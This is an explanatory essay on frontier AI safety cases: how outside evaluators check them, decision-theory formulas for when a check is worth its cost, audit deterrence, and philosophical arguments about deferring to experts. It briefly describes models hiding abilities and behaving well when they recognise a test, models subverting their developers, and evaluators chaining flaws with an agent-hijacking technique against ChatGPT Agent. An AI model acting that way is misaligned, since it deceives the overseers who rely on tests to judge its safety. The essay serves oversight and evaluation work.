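# When outside evaluators should check an AI developer's safety case and when they should defer to experts

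## Safety cases, outside evaluators and deference

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases for their regulators. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the idea, mainly to address the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe.

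Most people with a stake in a safety case did not write it and lack the training or the access to judge it. They can defer, which means accepting the experts' conclusion without examining the evidence for it, or they can have someone check the case, which takes time and money. A natural rule is to check when the expected benefit outweighs the time and money required. How well that rule works for frontier AI depends on what a check can reveal, who carries it out, and whom they would otherwise have to trust.

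### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators of dangerous industries had traditionally prescribed design rules and checked whether companies followed them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case makes the company do that work, and the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the company has argued convincingly that it is safe.

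Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). For example, suppose a company wants a hospital group to let its AI coding agent change the hospitals' appointment software without a person approving each change.

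- **Objective:** at most one change in 10,000 damages patients' records.
- **Scope:** this version of the agent, working on the appointment software only, for six months.
- **Argument:** the agent seldom attempts a damaging change, and an automatic filter, which screens every change, stops most of those it does attempt.
- **Evidence:** in a trial the agent made 3,000 changes and attempted nothing damaging. Engineers then planted 100 damaging changes, and the filter stopped 96.

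If an agent attempted a damaging change once in every 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of making 3,000 changes without attempting one. The company therefore uses one in 1,000 as a cautious estimate of how often its agent will try. It also cautiously assumes that the filter misses one damaging change in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed damaging change in every 10,000 changes, which is the limit.

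A safety case for a frontier model is harder to make. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer must show that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. No trial could measure a rate that low, so the developer argues from inability, claiming that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and tests show that the model does not reach them. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

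Safety cases also have critics in older industries, some of whom say they create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. They mainly object that AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing bad. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are one step among many. If they are right, an outside evaluator of an AI safety case has little to rely on except the quality of the final tests.

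### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes what it calls risk reports. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that make a later catastrophe more likely. It claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine pathways to harm and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report is much like a safety case, since it presents claims and evidence within a stated scope.

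Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report sets out the threats the company considers, the evidence about its models, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, from "very low" for automated research to low "but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

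A safety case concerns one system in one setting, whereas Anthropic's risk reports cover its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. A safety case also needs an objective that the system can fail to meet. Anthropic's ratings are verbal, and it is hard to show that a rating of "very low" is wrong. In the pilot, the company said that it understood the pathways too poorly to agree on a precise probability. Still, a risk report gives a conclusion, some reasoning and a set of facts, and an outsider can examine each of them.

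OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the older term, listing "safety cases" among the company's new processes. It says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

### Who relies on a safety case

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to train or release a model, then send the risk report to the board. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks anyway, the board must explicitly approve the decision.

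A regulator decides whether to allow an activity. Nuclear regulators that use safety cases must approve one before they license a plant. For AI, Buhl and colleagues also describe weaker arrangements, in which the regulator receives safety cases but cannot block a release, or consults them after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent.

A customer, such as the hospital group, decides whether to use the product and how closely to supervise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts insurers and investors among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. Members of the public have the least control. They can decide how far to trust a company and what laws to support, but they bear the risk of a bad release whether or not they use the model. So a check that is of little use to a customer who can cancel a contract can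 be very useful to a regulator whose mistake would affect everyone.

### The outside evaluators

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Non-profit groups do much of the prominent work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside the company.

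Governments have their own institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives an example of what an expert team can add. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, its staff combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

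Academics also evaluate models, and commercial firms have started to do so. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Independence is a problem for all of these evaluators, to varying degrees. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some of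 its people have close personal relationships with company employees, according to NPR. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and AI, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A hospital group that insisted on an evaluator with no ties might therefore find nobody competent to hire.

### Three things a check can test

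An evaluator can ask whether the facts in a safety case are correct, whether the argument supports the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is true. The answers can differ, as the hospital example shows.

Suppose somebody switched the filter off at night for maintenance and forgot to switch it back on. The company's statement that the filter screens every change would then be false. The argument would still be sufficient if the statement were true, so a reader who checked only the reasoning would approve the case.

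Suppose instead that the filter always runs and every stated fact is correct, but the engineers planted crude changes, such as commands to delete a whole table, while the agent's own errors are subtle. The filter's score of 96 out of 100 is then weak evidence of how many real errors it would catch. Without the filter, the evidence supports a limit of only one in 1,000, which is ten times too high, so the argument fails. The conclusion may still be true, because the agent may damage a record only once in 50,000 changes even without the filter.

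A developer can also reach a false conclusion through bad luck, even with correct facts and reasonable inference. If the agent attempts one damaging change in 900 and the filter misses one in ten of those, the system breaks the limit. But there is about a 1 in 28 chance that the agent would attempt no damaging changes in a trial of 3,000.

These tests require different kinds of access. Anyone with the document can examine the argument. Feakins and colleagues did so with a published template for an AI safety case and found that it placed evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. Checking the facts requires records, or staff who will answer questions. The example of the filter left off at night has a real counterpart, which The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters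 off*. To test the conclusion, an evaluator needs the system itself. METR came closest to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where it made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of reviewing what the companies had written.

Readers therefore have reason to ask what an evaluator means by "reviewed". Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any key claim. It does not separately ask them to confirm the stated facts, though a reviewer who found a false one could raise it as a disagreement.

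### Deferring, and to whom

A hospital manager defers if they read the summary of the company's safety case and sign the contract, and begins to check if they ask for the filter's logs. Most people will do some of both, and those who defer still have to choose whose judgement to adopt.

A developer's staff know the most about its models. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, so a false statement would have to get past many informed readers. But these readers work for a company that wants to release its models, and Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries.

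Outside evaluators could instead defer to the wider field of AI researchers. Broad agreement among qualified people is strong evidence when they have judged independently. If ten researchers have read only the developer's test results, the tenth opinion adds little to the first. There may also be no consensus to defer to, since experts disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is.

The last option is to defer to another evaluator who has already done a check, but this means accepting the limits of what that evaluator examined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that Apollo Research's work at OpenAI covers four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. A good result from that work would provide no evidence about biological weapons. The time an evaluator had also matters. SecureBio had four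 business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR found, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that 20 are often necessary.

Evaluators themselves defer to some extent. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also includes structured expert judgement among the kinds of evidence in AI safety cases, for use where test results are incomplete. An evaluator who checks every step of a case that uses such evidence will still find that part of it depends on expert opinion.

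Anyone who decides whether to check a safety case by weighing the benefit of the check against the resources it requires makes three assumptions. The first is that those resources are known in advance and someone can provide them. The second is that a person who defers to agreement among experts learns something about the system. The third is that evaluators can check the claims with the access, time and methods now available.

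## How to calculate whether a check is worth its cost

Decision theorists define the value of information as the difference between how well a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first and how well it is expected to turn out otherwise. Checking a safety case provides information, so the same calculation gives the most that anyone should spend on the check.

### Why information has value

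The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Someone who decides without looking must pick one act to cover every possible result of an experiment. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. Write g(k, j) for the utility of act j when the experiment gives result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

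Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing before seeing it. They are equal if the same act is best whatever the result, so information that could not change a decision has no value for that decision. The idea is older than Good's paper. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

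According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that the experiment does not disturb what it measures. Lighting a match to test whether it is dry violates this assumption, because the test uses up the match. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker is certain to learn correctly from the result and then act on it, which is a strong assumption about a company that has already announced a launch date. If there is only a 50% chance that the company would act on an alarm, a check that could stop a bad release is worth half as much as it would be if the company were certain to act.

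Ronald Howard calculated the value of information in a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract knowing only that its own costs are between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid is between 0 and 2. Its best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs first would add only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it is much more useful because the company can then bid just below it or stay out.

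Howard concluded from these figures that no accountant's study of the company's costs can be worth more than 1/96, the value of knowing those costs perfectly. An evaluator can likewise spend a limited budget on checking the facts in a safety case that would change the decision, even if other facts are more uncertain.

### The two formulas

Suppose a regulator must either release a model or withhold it, and can pay for a check first. Six quantities matter:

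- p, the probability that the system is unsafe, given what the experts have said
- L, the loss from releasing an unsafe system
- D, the loss from withholding a safe one
- s, the detection rate, which is the probability that the check raises an alarm when the system is unsafe
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when the system is safe
- c, the cost of the check, including staff time and any delay while the evaluators work

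Without a check, releasing the model has an expected loss of p·L and withholding it has an expected loss of (1−p)·D. The regulator's default is the option with the smaller expected loss, which is to release if p is below D/(L+D) and withhold if p is above it.

If release is the default, the check matters only when it raises an alarm. With probability p·s the alarm is correct and the regulator avoids the loss L. With probability (1−p)·f it is false and the regulator loses D by holding back a safe system. The check is therefore worth

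max(0, p·s·L − (1−p)·f·D) − c

If withholding is the default, the check matters only when it raises no alarm. With probability (1−p)·(1−f) the regulator releases a safe system and avoids the loss D. With probability p·(1−s) the check has missed a real danger, and the regulator suffers the loss L by releasing the system. The check is then worth

max(0, (1−p)·(1−f)·D − p·(1−s)·L) − c

The "max" is there because the regulator can ignore a result too weak to act on. Such a result is worth zero, but the regulator has still paid c.

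In many cases the first term is plainly zero. A hospital group that has signed a contract it cannot cancel gains nothing from a check of the AI agent it has bought, unless it can still change how it supervises the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove the equivalent for companies that evaluate an agent already in use. If the company cannot repair anything in response to the findings, the value of the evaluation programme is minus its cost. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests an exercise that helps to find such cases. The person deciding on a release lists the most important claims in the safety case and notes which could be removed without changing the decision, so that an evaluator with the list knows which claims do not need checking.

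### A worked example

Suppose releasing an unsafe model would cost $5,000 million and withholding a safe one would cost $100 million. The regulator should then release the model only if p, the probability that it is unsafe, is below 100/5,100, or about 0.02. The check flags 40% of unsafe models (s = 0.4) and 10% of safe ones (f = 0.1).

Before hearing from anyone, the regulator puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.2. Experts then read the safety case. Each would endorse the case for a safe system with probability 0.9 and the case for an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The odds that the model is unsafe start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and every endorsement multiplies them by 0.5/0.9. After five independent endorsements the odds are

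0.25 × (0.5/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.013

and p is also about 0.013. The default is to release. The check would save 0.013 × 0.4 × 5,000, or about 26, by catching an unsafe model, and lose 0.987 × 0.1 × 100, or about 10, through false alarms. It is worth about 16 before its cost, so the regulator should pay up to $16 million for it. A perfect check would be worth about 65.

The value of the check changes sharply with the number of endorsements.

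| Independent endorsements | p | Default | Value of the check before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | Withhold | 0 |
| 2 | 0.072 | Withhold | 0 |
| 3 | 0.041 | Withhold | 0 |
| 4 | 0.023 | Withhold | 18 |
| 5 | 0.013 | Release | 16 |
| 6 | 0.007 | Release | 5 |
| 7 | 0.004 | Release | 0 |

With three endorsements or fewer, the regulator would still withhold the model after a clear result. With seven, the regulator would release it despite an alarm, since an alarm only multiplies the odds by four. The check is useful only when p is between about 0.005 and 0.029, and its value is highest, about 29, when p is at the release threshold. A regulator who is either very worried or very confident therefore has reason to refuse this check. A better check would be useful over a wider range of p.

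### When the experts share a source

Suppose the regulator learns that all five experts relied on one person's analysis. The five endorsements then count as one, and p is about 0.12. Releasing the model has an expected loss of about 610, against 88 for withholding it, so the default changes to withholding. The check also becomes worthless, because even a clear result would lower p only to about 0.085, more than four times the release threshold. With the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate would have to exceed about 0.87 for a clear result to justify a release.

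Experts usually share some, but not all, of their evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction for a related problem, test prompts that resemble each other. It divides the number of items by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the five experts' judgements have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 3.6 independent experts, which makes withholding the default and the check worthless. Withholding is the better default even at a correlation of 0.05. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate when used in a probability calculation like this, but the direction of the effect is clear, and quite modest sharing of evidence can undo an apparently strong consensus.

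Adding experts who have read only the developer's test results does not solve the problem. Kaur points out that when all observations pass through one bottleneck, together they cannot carry more information than the bottleneck lets through.

Finding out what the experts read can therefore be more useful than testing the model. Suppose the regulator has the five endorsements and, before seeing them, thought it equally likely that the experts worked independently or that they all repeated one source. Allowing for both possibilities, p is about 0.08, so the regulator withholds the model and the technical check is worth nothing. Asking the experts what they relied on might take an afternoon and is worth about 12, because there is a 37% chance they will say they did their own work, in which case the regulator would release the model.

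The regulator also needs to know which experts were asked but did not endorse the system, because a developer that chooses which opinions to publish can make a divided group appear to agree. Under the same assumptions, an expert declines to endorse an unsafe system half the time and a safe one only a tenth of the time, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by five. If the developer asked six independent experts and published five endorsements, counting the sixth expert's refusal raises p from 0.013 to about 0.06, and the regulator should withhold approval.

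Several weak checks can be worth running together even when one alone is not. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both unknowns adds 29/96 to the profit, more than the 1/96 and 27/96 that they add separately. Similarly, for the regulator whose experts share a source, one check with s = 0.4 is worth nothing, but five independent checks of that quality are together worth about 4, and six about 18, if the regulator releases only when all of them are clear. The checks must fail for different reasons, because six evaluators who run the same test on the same version of the model accomplish little more than one.

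### Where the numbers come from

Evaluators can easily end up with a detection rate as low as 0.4. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. An evaluator who raises an alarm at any harmful answer would therefore detect such a model about 40% of the time. If a model that counts as safe gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 5,000, the same test raises a false alarm about 10% of the time. The worked example uses these two rates. The test's detection rate drops to 5% for a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000.

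Increasing the test to 3,000 prompts raises the detection rate to 95%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 45%. For the regulator whose experts share a source, this larger test is worth about 18, whereas the small one was worth nothing. A skilled attacker may provide the same value at lower cost. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-team campaign, meaning an organised attempt to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One such campaign would also be worth about 18 to this regulator. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both unsafe and safe models would be worth nothing, since its result would be equally likely whether the model was safe or unsafe.

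Evaluators can measure the detection rate by running their test on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Both rates also depend on what the developer shares. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks developers to supply the full design of their tests and any remaining doubts, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how an audit's success varies with those three resources. The rates also depend on who does the check, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether untrained people should check experts at all.

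An AI system may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so a detection rate measured on a cooperative system is too high for one that hides its abilities. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns against trusting a simple mathematical model in which a large enough test can reduce harm to any desired level. More testing of the same kind does not reduce harm that the test would never detect.

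Checks cost more as systems improve. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a minimum sample size for verifying a model's stated confidence to within a margin comparable to its error rate. That minimum grows with the inverse square of the error rate, so if the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, the evaluator needs at least on the order of 100 times as many examples. For very reliable systems, the cost of the check, c, may therefore be more than anyone will pay.

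The losses are uncertain too. If the regulator doubles L to 10,000, withholding becomes the default even with five independent endorsements, and the check is worth about 10 instead of 16. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* asks decision-makers to write down how much loss a refusal or delay would cause, but acknowledges that neither they nor their colleagues can check that figure accurately.

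Some regulators may not be able to give a single value for p. If a regulator can say only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.12, the check is worth about 10 at one end of the range and nothing at the other. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise probabilities under plausible theories of how they should decide, so even free evidence is not always worth having. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, suggests that people who refuse to name a probability often do have one, but expect it to change as soon as they learn more. On this view, information is worth most to such people, provided that it is cheap and that waiting for it does little harm. For frontier AI, Askell's view seems more useful in practice because a regulator has to decide anyway, but it does not make the resulting number more accurate.

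A check also goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability drifted even between recorded software updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current state was as large as the biggest change that followed any update, although they call this estimate imprecise. In their model, the best interval between evaluations shrinks as drift gets faster and grows with the square root of the cost, so a check that is four times as expensive should happen half as often. A safety case for six months of use may therefore need more than one check, and c should include the cost of all of them.

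### Published rules of the same kind

Engineers already use value of information to decide how much to verify. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), named after the safety standard "as low as reasonably practicable", applies it to complex models in safety-critical work. It compares the best decision given current evidence with the best decision given new verification data. In its example, verification is most valuable when the competing strategies have similar expected costs, just as the regulator's check is most valuable near the release threshold.

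*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies a similar rule to businesses considering a trial of an AI system. It recommends a trial only if the information is worth more than it costs, or if there is a separate reason to run one. A "shadow run" reveals the system's errors but not its business value, so it counts as worthless for estimating that value, though it may still be worth funding to learn about risk.

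Kaur comes closer to AI safety cases, with a rule to release a model when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. This is the release threshold from the worked example in another form. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds. The regulator would need 915 clean test prompts to rule out a harm rate of one in 100 in favour of one in 200, and 92,097 to rule out one in 10,000 in favour of one in 20,000. A regulator can use Kaur's calculation to decide how much evidence to require before release, but not whether that evidence is worth gathering.

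The policy paper *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026) proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective. It says that the information an evaluation provides has several dimensions, which no single measure can capture. This is a fair objection to a rule that reduces a check to two error rates. The paper calls for research on how to compare this information with the burden.

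None of these works states a rule for when an outsider should pay to check an AI developer's safety case. The two formulas above provide such a rule, built from standard parts. Their arithmetic is sound if the assumptions hold, but no regulator or evaluator has tested them on real decisions.

### Checks as a deterrent

So far the developer has been a bystander. In practice a developer that expects a check may write a more honest safety case. Suppose it gains g by overstating the safety of its system and loses P if a check exposes the overstatement. If evaluators check with probability q, and a check exposes an overstatement with probability s, the expected penalty is q·s·P. Overstating does not pay when

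q ≥ g/(s·P)

If a developer gains g = 20 by overstating its safety case, the penalty P for being caught is 200, and a check has a chance s = 0.4 of exposing a misleading claim, then checking one safety case in four is enough to cancel the expected gain. If the penalty is only 40, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.25, and the developer gains by overstating even if a check is certain. The chance of exposing a misleading claim may be higher or lower than the chance of detecting an unsafe system.

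Evaluators can check fewer cases if a developer that is caught also forfeits its gain, as in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models a party that submits reasons for a proposed action to an auditor. With the figures above, checking 23% of cases would then suffice. False alarms increase the checking needed because they make honesty less protective. If a check would wrongly accuse an honest developer 10% of the time, evaluators would have to check one case in three.

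Robert Townsend's 1979 model of "costly state verification" suggests which claims to check. In the model, a lender can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an audit. The lender audits only borrowers who say they cannot make the agreed repayment, because they are the ones who could gain by lying. A regulator could likewise accept a developer's admission that an AI model is dangerous and check only claims that a model is safe.

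This calculation assumes that evaluators will carry out the checks they have promised. Economists use "inspection games" to study what happens when they might not. If every developer is honest, an evaluator who pays for each check is tempted to stop checking, and developers are then tempted to overstate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game for an AI model that answers questions and a second model that audits the answers. In the only equilibrium, both models randomise. The probability of an audit equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the size of the penalty, which matches the formula above for a check that never misses misbehaviour.

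In that equilibrium, how often the answering model behaves well depends on the auditor's payoffs, not on the penalty for bad behaviour. Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for each catch, loses 4 for each audit, and loses another 2 when the audited answer turns out to be fine. The answering model then behaves well half the time, however severe the penalty, because a harsher penalty only leads the auditor to audit less. This gives regulators a strong reason to fix the rate of checks in advance, by law or by contract, rather than leave it to evaluators who must justify each check.

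How the evaluators are paid matters for the same reason. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to reward private regulators of AI companies. If regulators receive a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, they earn nothing once companies behave. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator and takes the payment back if it later discovers wrongdoing at a company that regulator oversees. This gives regulators a reason to keep looking, but it requires someone else who can discover what they missed.

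Repeated checks can compensate for a low detection rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and finds a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. Repeated audits are therefore useful for deterring a company that will be in business for years, but they are less reassuring where one release could cause irreversible harm before the next audit.

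*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a company that chooses how thoroughly to remove people's data from an AI model and an auditor who chooses how intensively to inspect it. The auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the company's system, which outside evaluators of frontier AI often don't. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a regulator who can either trust developers or require verification, while commentators investigate the developers' claims. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* lists explicitly modelling the costs of testing as one of the improvements still to make.

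Deterring developers from overstating their safety cases also makes experts' opinions more useful to a regulator who defers to them. In the worked example, experts endorse unsafe systems less often than safe ones because something in the safety case shows the danger. If developers could overstate without risk, an unsafe system's case might look as good as a safe one's. Experts would then endorse both equally often, and the regulator couldn't use their endorsements to tell the two apart. So a regulator who would never check a particular case may still need a policy of checking some cases at random, to keep the experts' opinions informative.

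### Who pays for a published check

Once an evaluator publishes a result, anyone can use it at no extra cost. Suppose 50 hospital groups are considering the same AI agent, and a check would cost $100,000 and be worth $16,000 to each group. The check would be worth $800,000 in total, but no group has reason to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Economists call this free-riding, and because of it, evaluators who depend on individual customers will check too little.

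Askell's example of a drug trial shows how quickly the benefit of a check grows with the number of users. A new drug is equally likely to add two years to patients' lives or ten, and the established drugs add five on average. If doctors prescribe the new drug without a trial, patients gain an average of six years. After a conclusive trial, doctors would keep the new drug if it added ten years and switch back to the established drugs if it added two, so patients would gain an average of seven and a half. The trial costs $5,000 regardless of the number of patients, and it adds an average of a year and a half to each patient's life.

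Developers have less reason than the public to pay for a check, because other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. In the earlier example, the check was worth $16 million to a regulator with five independent endorsements. A developer with the same endorsements that would suffer only a tenth of the loss from an unsafe release, but all of the loss from withholding a safe model, would put L at 500. The check would then save the developer less than 3 and lose it about 10 through false alarms, so the developer would find it worthless even if everyone at the company were honest and careful.

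The public benefits from a check only if it can learn the result. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. If a developer pays for a check and keeps an unfavourable result private, the check improves only the developer's own decision, and only if the developer acts on the result. A developer that publishes only favourable results may also mislead everyone else.

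A published check can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose one evaluator finds nothing wrong and the 50 hospital groups all install the agent because of that review. A fifty-first group takes their agreement as strong evidence that the agent is safe. But all 50 decisions rely on the same review and share any errors in it, so the group would learn more by paying for a second check that uses a different method.

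## Philosophical arguments for deferring and for checking

The value of a check depends partly on who carries it out. Some philosophers argue that an untrained person who examines the experts' evidence usually ends up further from the truth than one who takes the experts' word. Others reply that the experts' word is worth taking only if the experts have examined the evidence for themselves. Most of this debate concerns ordinary people and public controversies such as climate change. An outside evaluator of an AI safety case has training that those people lack, and has sometimes seen evidence that others have not.

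### Huemer's argument for deferring

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three strategies for someone who wants to form a true belief about a controversial issue or, failing that, to avoid a false one. The first, which he calls "credulity", is to adopt the view that most experts hold. The second is to suspend judgement at once. The third, "critical thinking", is to gather the arguments from all sides and assess them without giving any weight to the fact that an expert accepts them. Huemer thinks critical thinking is never the best of the three in ordinary cases, although philosophy textbooks usually recommend it.

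The argument makes assumptions about both parties. The experts are intelligent, well informed about the issue and have spent considerable time on it. The inquirer is an ordinary person with no exceptional advantages, and in particular does not have important evidence that most experts lack. If the experts agree, critical thinking can then end in three ways:

- The inquirer comes to agree with the experts, and gains nothing, because they could have adopted the same belief without the work.
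- The inquirer comes to disagree, and is probably wrong. Any single expert is no more likely to err than the inquirer is, and the whole community is less likely still.
- The inquirer cannot decide, and has probably missed the chance of a true belief through some oversight of their own.

When experts disagree, Huemer recommends suspending judgement. Someone who investigates anyway will either reach no view, which leaves them where they started, or reach one they should not trust, since people with more knowledge and time have failed to settle the matter.

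Huemer argues against the compromise of consulting the experts and also looking at the evidence. He says the inquirer's own impression should count for less than one typical expert's, so it would barely affect the overall judgment. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner would still expect to benefit from the extra information. But real people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and Huemer thinks the tiny gain does not justify that risk.

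Huemer also describes a student who, after passing a course in critical thinking, studies a question in moral philosophy and announces the answer. Few professors would adopt that answer on the student's word. If the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to accept the answer, it is hard to see why the student should accept it. Similarly, if no informed colleague would change their mind on hearing an evaluator's finding, the evaluator needs a reason for being more confident than the colleague is.

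This argument is about what to believe, but a regulator has to decide what to do. The regulator in the worked example should withhold a model if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds about 0.02. Suppose expert agreement has lowered that probability to 0.01, and a lay reader who judges safety cases correctly 60% of the time says the model is unsafe. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the experts', the probability rises only to 0.015, and the regulator should still release the model. If an evaluator who is right 90% of the time says the model is unsafe, the probability rises to about 0.08. The experts are still very probably right, as Huemer says, but the regulator should now withhold the model. Before subtracting its cost, the evaluator's check is worth about $35 million to the regulator, and the lay reader's is worth nothing.

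Matheson (2022) argues in *Why Think for Yourself?* that a patient can reasonably believe the first doctor and still get a second opinion before a serious procedure, because a high-stakes action calls for more justification than a belief does. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can accept that the experts are probably right and still have good reason to check.

### How research can make an untrained person worse off

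In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) agrees that deferring is the more reliable route to knowledge and explains how doing one's own research can backfire. People who reject official accounts are often diligent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some online groups that opposed masks encouraged members to analyse the raw infection figures and held tutorials on how to do it. Diligent people can still be misled, because plausible but misleading material is plentiful and they lack the training to recognise it. Research can also weaken a true belief. A reader who correctly trusted the experts may meet dozens of objections they cannot answer, and then they are no longer justified in holding that belief.

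Levy stresses that expertise is narrow. A cognitive neuroscientist may be unable to assess a claim in developmental neuroscience. Similarly, a team of experts in testing AI agents may be novices at judging whether a model's answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus. The same evaluator can therefore have an expert's reasons to check one claim in a safety case and a novice's reasons to defer on another, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are an expert on the case as a whole.

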